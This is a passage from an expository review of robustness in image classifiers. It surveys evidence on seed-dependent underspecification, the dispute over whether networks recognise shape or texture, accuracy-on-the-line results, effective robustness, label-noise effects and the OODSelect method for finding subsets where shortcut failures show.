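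They tried this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label perfectly, but in each of four tests only one of them was. Ordinary training produced a network that was right 99.8% of the time when that picture was the handwritten digit, and about half the time otherwise, which is chance. With eight networks and some further training, the best network for each test scored 99.7% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles.

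The collages show how much usable information a network can fail to use after ordinary training, but they are an imperfect example of equal accuracy. A simple network trained directly on the vehicle test reached only 68.6%, so a network that relied on vehicles alone would probably have been less accurate than one that used the digits, even on images from the training source.

The Camelyon17 benchmark is a more realistic case, in which networks have to recognise tumours in slides of human tissue from hospitals absent from training. Teney and colleagues took one trained network, kept its internal features fixed and retrained only the last step. With ordinary training, changing the seed made almost no difference. With their penalties, accuracy at the new hospitals varied widely and did not track accuracy at the training hospitals. The best result from the full method averaged 82.5% on the test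 hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The same features could therefore support alternatives that changing the seed did not reveal.

The 82.5% assumes that the best network is chosen using labels from the test hospitals, though this may not need many labels. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the networks' accuracy on those images had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set. Engineers can choose a network much more easily if they can collect even a small labelled sample from the place where they will use it.

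Large differences in ordinary accuracy can still be informative. BiT beat ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images and on every stress test in the table above. Teney and colleagues accept that ordinary accuracy may be a useful rule of thumb, because real data share some structure, but nobody yet knows where the rule stops working. Ordinary accuracy is least useful for choosing among networks with almost the same score, though it can still help there. BiT networks that did slightly better on ImageNet also tended to do better on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

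### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies find the same kind of variation in newer networks, although most do not repeat D'Amour and colleagues' full comparison between ordinary and shifted images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks on five kinds of medical image, 50 for each combination of image type and architecture. Within each group of 50, only the initial weights of the last layer differed. In all but two cases, a statistical test could not distinguish a network from the best in its group. Yet the networks in a group disagreed on anywhere from 1.2% of images, in one group of blood-cell networks, to 50%, in one group of breast-ultrasound networks.

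Even without any distribution shift, a patient's diagnosis can depend on the random seed. These results do not show how the networks would perform at a new hospital. Some of the groups also look equal partly because their test sets are small. Accuracy in one breast-ultrasound group varied by up to 16%, and the statistical test still found no reliable difference.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. The number of networks with near-best accuracy was a poor guide to how much those networks disagreed. Changing the initial weights often produced fewer such networks than changing the order of the images, but more disagreement among them.

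There is less evidence on shifted images. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a repeated run of a pretrained network adapted to outline polyps, with the same seed but some remaining randomness in the software. The two runs' overlap with the correct outlines, scored from 0 to 1, differed by up to 0.013 on out-of-distribution images and 0.004 on validation images. This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' pattern, but one repeat cannot establish it. In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), the fully trained models all scored above 96% on a random split of the images, with a standard deviation below 0.4%. Scores fell and the standard deviation rose as the test images became less like the training images.

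Other results suggest that retraining changes relatively little. *Nanopath* (2026) describes small models for tissue slides, trained using two recipes with three seeds each. The recipes' combined scores were about 0.62 and 0.65, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.0004. But a combined score can hide changes on individual tasks, and this was not a test of distribution shift. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares the visual patterns that networks use to represent photographs of birds. Two versions of a pretrained network called DINO, adapted with different seeds, had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 between DINO and a network with different pretraining. The seed changed some of the patterns, but the two versions shared most of them.

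### Whether more data removes the ambiguity

The main objection to the sceptic's second premise is that underspecification should shrink as the training set grows. Each added image eliminates the rules that mislabel it, so adding images can never increase the number of rules that fit. With enough images, perhaps only good rules remain.

Adding training images helps if they separate the rules the network could have learned. A rule that identifies cows by grass fails on a cow on a beach and on a camel in a meadow. If 0.05% of cow pictures show the cow off grass, a million of them include about 500 exceptions, and a network that relies on grass has to memorise them all. Engineers could collect 500 exceptions much sooner by photographing cows on beaches.

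*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with coloured digits. The link between colour and label varied across the training data, so the data contained evidence against relying on colour. As the training set grew from 500 to 2,000 images, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network under changed conditions rose from 69% to 90%. The accuracy of a comparison network that saw the digits only in grey rose from 82% to 93%, so the gap between the two shrank from 13 percentage points to 3.

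More images do not help if they repeat the same correlation, as the extra pasture photographs do in the proof about unseen beaches. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified setting with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. If the link between the shortcut and the label is identical in every training environment, no amount of data from those environments is enough to identify the features whose relationship to the label stays the same elsewhere. The theorem does not cover deep networks trained on photographs.

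Large real collections usually fall between these cases, because they contain some exceptions to most correlations but not necessarily enough. BiT, which is larger than ResNet-50 and was pretrained on more data, had much better average results on every stress test in the table. However, its results varied less between training runs than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast.

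More accurate networks tend to disagree less because they make fewer errors. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger architecture for retinal scans, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations of the networks' predictions also became more consistent as the training set grew.

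But networks can all give the same wrong answer. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every network in a group mislabelled in the same way. If 50 cow classifiers all learned to respond to grass, more pasture photographs could make them agree more closely, but they would all still mislabel a cow on a beach.

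## The dispute over whether networks recognise texture or shape

Comparing networks with one another cannot reveal a shortcut they all share, so researchers also compare networks with people. They have most often studied whether networks recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by texture, such as the pattern of an animal's coat. Reliance on overall shape would be a good sign that a cow classifier could recognise cows on beaches, but eight years of experiments have not settled whether networks rely on it.

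### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) compared people with four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), including ResNet-50. They first used silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people. The missing texture was one possible cause, but networks also often fail on pictures unlike their training images.

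They therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

The full test has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, covering 16 categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked a category. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

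shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Small patches of an ImageNet photograph are often enough to identify its label, which may be why the networks scored so low. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches up to 33 pixels wide. It cannot detect the overall shape of a large object, yet the right label was among its top five predictions for 86.4% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

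The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the standard network under every distortion they tried except blur. The architecture had not changed, so the standard network's low shape bias must have come at least partly from its training images.

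### Shape bias in later networks

Many later networks have scored higher than those four. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every layer, had a higher shape bias than most CNNs, but no model matched people. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) reports that more accurate networks generally had a higher shape bias, with large differences between architecture families.

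In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three versions each of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. On the original cue-conflict images, all three DINOv2 networks clearly preferred shape, but only one OpenCLIP network did. On a new set of images designed to make each cue easy to recognise, all six networks preferred shape.

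A high shape bias does not guarantee robustness. The 2021 comparison included five ResNet-50s adversarially trained on deliberately altered images. The stronger this training was, the higher the network's shape bias, and these networks outscored nearly all the others. But they became more vulnerable to random damage to the image, and turning a picture by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of adversarial training on shape preference with their new images, so the cue-conflict score may have risen for a reason other than a stronger preference for shape.

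### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, describe several faults in the test. One is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so elephant skin fills the whole picture while the cat's outline appears only once. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test with the background texture masked out. Measured shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although the networks and the objects' outlines had not changed.

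The textures also contain shapes. The "bottle" texture, for instance, is a picture of many bottles side by side, and style transfer can carry over the bottles' colours and parts of their contours. The human scores may be flawed too, because participants answered by clicking icons of each category's silhouette. Burgert and colleagues suspect that this encouraged participants to match shapes when they were unsure.

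Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original images. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A network's success or failure in naming a texture is hard to interpret if people can't agree on what the texture represents.

Shape bias does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers the researchers allow. When Kim and colleagues let standard networks choose from every ImageNet label, the networks named the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. Limiting the choice to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, and the shape bias calculated from these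 averages rose from 16% to 40%.

On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on Kim and colleagues' own images. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, and adjusted the images so that both cues were about equally clear. The 0.49 therefore shows how the network behaves when the two cues are about equally strong, which may not be the case in ordinary photographs.

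### Removing one cue at a time

A network might follow texture when the cues conflict and still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. To measure this dependence directly, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. This time, the participants chose from a list of names instead of icons.

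The researchers disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid for the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape, such as the contours of parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

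| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

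The 6 × 6 shuffle lowered every network's accuracy by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. They attribute much of this reliance to training, because a modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept under the shuffle. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

The table gives less support to the idea that networks use overall shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from smoothing than from the 3 × 3 shuffle. People also lost very little accuracy from that shuffle, so its large squares probably leave enough of the object to recognise.

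The researchers also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. The networks trained on satellite photographs relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. The colour of a stain or a rash may be diagnostic, so relying on colour in medical images is not a sign of a fault.

Each percentage in the table depends on both what the network uses and how much useful information the alteration destroyed. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures of the images, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture information. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference makes the losses hard to compare.

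Their remedy is to estimate how much each alteration blurs the boundaries between categories. They describe every image by a fixed set of simple measurements, which do not come from the networks under test. Let J be the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

damage = 1 − J for the altered images / J for the originals

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that the networks depended more on texture than on shape.

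But Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the method of comparison. At one representative setting, four of the five CNNs already lost more performance from blur than from warping before any matching for damage. Warping bends an object's parts but usually leaves them connected, whereas shuffling cuts them apart, which could explain some of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues. Blur also weakens edges, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from damage to shape.

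### The 2026 position paper

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) tried to avoid these problems by using artificial pictures. Each picture is 28 pixels wide and contains either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random place and size on a plain background. Shape or texture alone is enough to classify every training picture correctly, so the training data do not favour either cue.

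Kayyam trained networks on 5,000 pictures and then ran both kinds of test. In the conflict test, the squares had dots and the circles had stripes. In the suppression tests, the pictures contained only the shape or only the texture. The networks were almost always right when both cues agreed, but they generally classified by texture when the cues conflicted. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two methods gave the same result. Kayyam concludes that CNNs favour texture over overall shape because of their architecture, and that more data will not change this.

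The experiment is good evidence that networks can fail to use shape even when it is perfectly reliable, but weaker evidence about the cause. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network, which has no convolutions, and both, like the CNN, did better with texture alone. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. A variant of the CNN in which fewer units are active at once relied more on shape, which suggests that architecture matters, but the improvement disappeared on textured versions of two standard datasets of small images.

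The preference may also depend on the particular stripes and dots. Hermann and colleagues' networks favoured easily extracted features, and bold stripes may be easier to extract than the outline of a small square. Paler stripes might have reversed the result. Texture also filled the whole of each texture-only picture, so that no shape was visible, and these pictures therefore contained far more texture than the training pictures.

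### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when texture and shape point to different labels, and the suppression test measures how much accuracy it loses without one of them. The two tests can give different answers without contradicting each other, just as a person might identify a friend by voice when a mask hides the face but still go by the face whenever it is visible.

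The two sides also mean different things by "shape". Burgert and colleagues include the contours of parts, such as a cat's ear. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* says that researchers have mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of overall shape. A network that recognises cats by their ears, wherever the ears appear in the picture, would be using shape by the first definition but not the second. Baker, Cutler and colleagues, in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, point out that shading and contours inside an object also convey its shape, so even an outline leaves out some of what people see.

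Once we allow for these differences, the results agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides find that standard CNNs rely heavily on local detail, and neither shows that CNNs recognise objects by their overall shape as people do.

The remaining disagreement is whether training can change the networks' preference for texture. The evidence favours Burgert and colleagues on behaviour, since repainted images and modern training recipes each produced large changes in ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. Kayyam replies that such methods change what a network does without changing the underlying mechanism, and that the preference for texture returns when conditions change, which a test of behaviour under one set of conditions cannot refute.

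### Whether networks and people make the same mistakes

Another approach avoids defining shape or texture. If a network recognised objects as people do, it should misclassify the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency.

Give the same images to a person and a network, and let p and q be the shares they get right. Two observers can agree often merely because both are usually right. If their errors were independent, the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong would be

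expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means both make errors on the same images, 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means they agree less than that. Suppose a person and a network each get 95 of 100 images right. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%. If they share three of their five errors, they agree on 96 images and κ is 0.58. If they share none, they agree on 90 images and κ is −0.05.

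On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Despite their different designs, the two networks made largely the same errors, and these mostly differed from people's.

A high κ would not have proved that a network works the way people do. The researchers treat similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient, since different processes can give the same result, just as two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different steps.

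The larger study from 2021 used 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but their errors differed from people's. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), but not on the other 12, which included rotated images and images with altered contrast or colour.

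More training data often increased error consistency, but the number of images did not determine it. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, came close to people on several measures. Noisy Student, trained on about 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar images may make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts. In support, they found that two copies of one architecture trained on very different images made less similar errors than two different architectures trained on the same images.

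Newer studies still find a gap between networks and people. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of altered images made to test networks trained on web-scale data, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between networks and people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) finds that, across several types of distortion, people's errors agreed more with other people's than with those of almost any network tested.

The gap is harder to interpret when the network is very accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that κ necessarily approaches zero as a network's accuracy approaches 100%. If a person gets 75% of the images right and a network gets 99%, κ cannot exceed 0.06, even if the person also misclassifies every image the network misclassifies. Some of the low κ values on the sets where networks outperformed people may therefore be due to the networks' high accuracy.

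People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares the answers ten people gave when shown silhouettes. κ averaged 0.489 across pairs of people but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a network could match some people's errors fairly well and other people's hardly at all.

### How a cow classifier could pass these tests

The cue-conflict images were made from pictures of objects on white backgrounds, so they can be used to test whether a classifier goes by a cat's outline or an elephant's skin, but not whether it uses grass to identify cows.

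Suppose instead that we ran Burgert and colleagues' tests on the classifier, using photographs of cows in green fields. If it labelled every green picture "cow", neither shuffling the squares nor smoothing the texture would affect it, because the field would still be green. Its accuracy would fall only when we removed the colour, and we might conclude that it depended on colour without realising that the colour came from the grass. Error consistency would not help with clear photographs like these, because people and the classifier would both make almost no errors.

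A behavioural test covers only the features that its designers chose to vary in the pictures. We could test whether a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows by pasting cows onto sand, but only because we already suspect that it does. A classifier that passed could still depend on a trace left by the camera, or on some other feature that nobody had thought to test.

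## What held-out robustness tests measure

Researchers can look for failures nobody has thought of by testing a network on images from a different source, instead of choosing a feature to vary. If they photograph cows at 50 new farms, the backgrounds, breeds, cameras and weather all change at once. A drop in accuracy then reveals a problem even if nobody can name the cause. But each test covers only one or a few members of the family Q, and a good score is evidence about other members only if they resemble the ones tested.

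### The main kinds of test

The table lists five widely used tests. WILDS is a group of datasets from practical applications, and the other four use ImageNet's categories.

| Test | Images | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary ImageNet test images that software has blurred or otherwise corrupted | Image quality |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Small details of how crowdworkers helped to select the images |
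| ObjectNet | New photographs of real objects | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories | Style |
| WILDS | Tissue slides, wildlife photographs, satellite images and others | Hospital, place or date |

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes synthetic shifts, which people create by altering existing test images with software, from natural shifts, which come from differences in lighting, location or how people collected the images. ImageNet-C is synthetic and the other four are natural.

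The WILDS datasets come closest to the situation of an engineer about to release a model. The wildlife test uses photographs from camera traps that are absent from the training data. The satellite test uses training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the model's accuracy in the world region where it is least accurate. This score is a small-scale version of the worst-case measure that defines robust error. The tissue slides in Camelyon17, also part of WILDS, differ between hospitals mainly in how the staff stained and scanned them.

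ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift of the five. Fang and colleagues report that most networks trained on ImageNet still lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, although people do about equally well on both sets.

Scores have improved considerably since these tests appeared. In D'Amour and colleagues' 2020 experiments, BiT classified about twice as many ObjectNet images correctly as ResNet-50. CLIP networks then cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to about six percentage points, after years of new training techniques had made no difference to it. Developers now train networks on much larger collections, so the best current scores are probably higher, but they are also harder to interpret because a large enough collection may contain the same kinds of image as the test.

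### Accuracy on the line

For many of these shifts, a network's ordinary test score predicts its score on the new images very closely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. For each pair of image sources, they trained a varied set of models on one source, tested every model on both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

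They stretched both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the scale spreads out the differences near 100%. On these axes, the models fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution scores that the line accounts for.

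| Training source | Test source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| WILDS satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| WILDS camera traps | New traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| WILDS camera traps | New traps, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

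The line usually runs below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy on the new source, but by a predictable amount. The amount of training data does not affect the line. When Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, the models with less data were less accurate on both sources but stayed on the same line. For shifts like these, an engineer who collects more images from the original source can expect higher accuracy under the new conditions and can estimate the likely gain from the plot. Drawing the plot requires labelled images from the new source, although some statistical methods try to estimate accuracy without them.

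### Effective robustness

If two networks differ in ordinary accuracy, we would expect them to differ on shifted images too. Effective robustness measures what remains after allowing for this. Researchers fit a curve β to a group of baseline networks, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy they would expect from a network with an ordinary accuracy of x. Then

effective robustness of f = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

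Suppose that, on the baseline curve, moving from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.57. A network that is right 75% of the time on ImageNet has odds of 3 to 1. On ImageNetV2, its odds fall to 1.7 to 1, or 63% accuracy, which matches the typical 12-point loss. The table applies the same curve to three invented networks.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Expected from the curve | Effective robustness |
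|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 63% | 63% | 0 points |
| B | 85% | 78% | 76% | 2 points |
| C | 75% | 69% | 63% | 6 points |

Network C loses six points, as CLIP networks typically do, and has the highest effective robustness. But B is right more often on the new images, so an engineer who expects only images like those in ImageNetV2 should choose B. Effective robustness helps show whether a training method does more than raise ordinary accuracy. It does not show whether a network's error is low, and a network with zero effective robustness can still be good enough for its purpose.

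### The optimistic reading

Many researchers have taken accuracy on the line as a sign that shortcuts seldom matter in practice. If networks improved their ordinary scores by learning shortcuts, the highest scorers would rely on shortcuts most and do worst once the shortcuts stopped working, so the points would slope downwards. Because the points slope upwards, whatever makes a network better on ordinary images apparently makes it better on new ones too. This would weaken the sceptic's second premise, that held-out accuracy does not separate networks that use shortcuts from those that don't.

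Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which such a line appears. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift moves the clouds' centres in a random direction, shrinks or stretches the distance between them by a factor α and changes the clouds' spread by a factor γ. They prove that, with high probability,

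probit of shifted accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × probit of ordinary accuracy

and the possible deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whichever direction a given classifier relies on, so the shift hardly favours one classifier over another.

The proof depends on the shift being independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A shortcut that fails could have a similar effect without an adversary. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows loses that cue when the cows are on beaches instead of pastures, so the shift is, in effect, not independent of the classifier.

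The line can also rise when all the networks rely heavily on a shortcut, provided they rely on it equally. Suppose no cow classifier in a group can recognise a cow off grass. On ordinary pictures, where all the cows stand on grass, one classifier recognises 80% of them and another recognises 90% because it is less affected by blur. On a new source where half the cows stand on sand, the first recognises 40% and the second 45%. The second is still better, and the points lie on a perfect line, but both miss every cow on sand. The upward slope therefore reflects differences between networks. A shortcut they share would lower the whole line, and most of the lines in these studies do lie below the diagonal.

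### Cases where the line disappears or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on the new data had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on the original data. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images could also weaken the relationship, depending on the kind of noise. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent at each pixel, but 0.93 when it had the same statistical structure as the images.

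A reversed line would be stronger evidence of shortcuts. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for one on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained a much larger set with a penalty that pushes classifiers to rely on different features.

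Among classifiers built on the same pretrained network, longer training tended to raise accuracy at the training hospitals slightly and lower it at the new one. The pattern was clearer in the second, more varied set. In some cases, accuracy at the new hospital first rose along with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell, possibly because the classifiers had begun to fit details specific to the training hospitals.

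Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the networks they chose to compare. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretrained networks together, the downward trend vanished. The points formed a vertical strip because the networks had similar ordinary accuracies but widely different accuracies at the new hospital. Comparing many architectures may not help much, since different architectures often learn similar features.

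They found inverse correlations to some extent in four of the five other datasets they examined, including Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird is strongly linked to the background. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy was highest would have missed the versions that did best under the shift.

Teney and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that adding a feature whose link to the label changes between sources can lower the ordinary loss and raise the loss on shifted data. The proof shows that this reversal is possible, but they accept that its frequency is difficult to estimate. In the Camelyon17 experiment, they retrained only the last layer, and the reversal was hard to see for some pretrained networks. These results suggest that an engineer can't assume, without checking, that performance on shifted data will improve with ordinary performance on a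 new task.

### Label noise

Wrong training labels can also reverse the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, using digits whose colour partly predicted the label. They corrupted a share of the training labels and trained each network until it fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Then they tested the networks on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less informative. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy did better on this test when there was little label noise, but worse when there was more.

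The same thing happened in an experiment with satellite photographs, in which the researchers trained more than 400 networks of several designs and sizes. In the training data, the region of the world partly predicted the type of site, and the researchers added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The correlation was negative among networks that had completely memorised the noisy labels. It was positive among networks trained without added noise and, more weakly, among those that had not fully memorised the noise. Further tests suggested that the negative correlation also required the misleading feature.

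Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to how networks memorise wrong labels. No sensible rule labels a photograph of an airport "hospital", so a network can fit that label only by using details that have nothing to do with airports. Its answers then depend on many irrelevant details, so a shift that changes those details can change the answers. A strong shortcut makes this worse because a network that relies on it learns less from the features that matter.

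In a simulation with linear models, enlarging the training set always raised ordinary accuracy, but when some labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy under the shift. At a fixed error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. The theorem covers only linear classifiers that meet several conditions, and a noise level of 0.5 is far higher than we would expect in a carefully labelled dataset. Still, large datasets from the web are often labelled automatically, and engineers commonly train networks until they fit almost every example.

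### OODSelect

Across networks, accuracy on ordinary images can correlate positively with accuracy on a whole shifted test set but negatively with accuracy on part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such parts. The paper also cites an earlier theoretical analysis, led by the same first author, which recommends giving priority to test sets without accuracy on the line. This is because, if the best network on ordinary images is always the best on the shifted ones, the shift may not make shortcuts fail. Scores on a benchmark of such shifts would rise with ordinary accuracy and reveal little about shortcuts.

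OODSelect works as follows.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same source, and measure each one's ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which images in the shifted test set each network labels correctly.
3. Choose a size S, and search for the S images on which the correlation between the networks' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on those images is as low as possible.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the researchers give every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually, with a penalty for departing from the chosen subset size.

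For each of four image tests, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the networks, so a few unusual networks affect it less. The percentages come from the image counts.

| Test set | Images | Correlation on all images | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
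| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camera traps, new location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |

Smaller subsets often gave stronger reversals. On 30,000 of the X-rays, both kinds of correlation were −0.99. The effect varies a great deal between datasets. In PACS, where networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches, the largest reversed subset contained only about 6% of the images.

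Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, but their evidence for this is weaker for hospital 5 than for the X-rays. The rank correlation on hospital 5's largest subset is positive, which suggests that a minority of networks produced the negative figure. The correlation for hospital 4 is 0.99, whereas Miller and colleagues' plot of Camelyon17 shows no clear line. The two studies used different networks and may have used different hospitals, and these correlations depend on which networks and hospitals researchers include.

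### Whether the selection creates the effect

Anyone who searches through enough subsets of images can find a strange one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues divided their networks at random into three groups. They used 60% to choose the images, 20% to choose the method's settings and 20% to calculate the correlations they report. If the chosen images had only matched accidental errors in the first group, the reversal should have disappeared in the last group.

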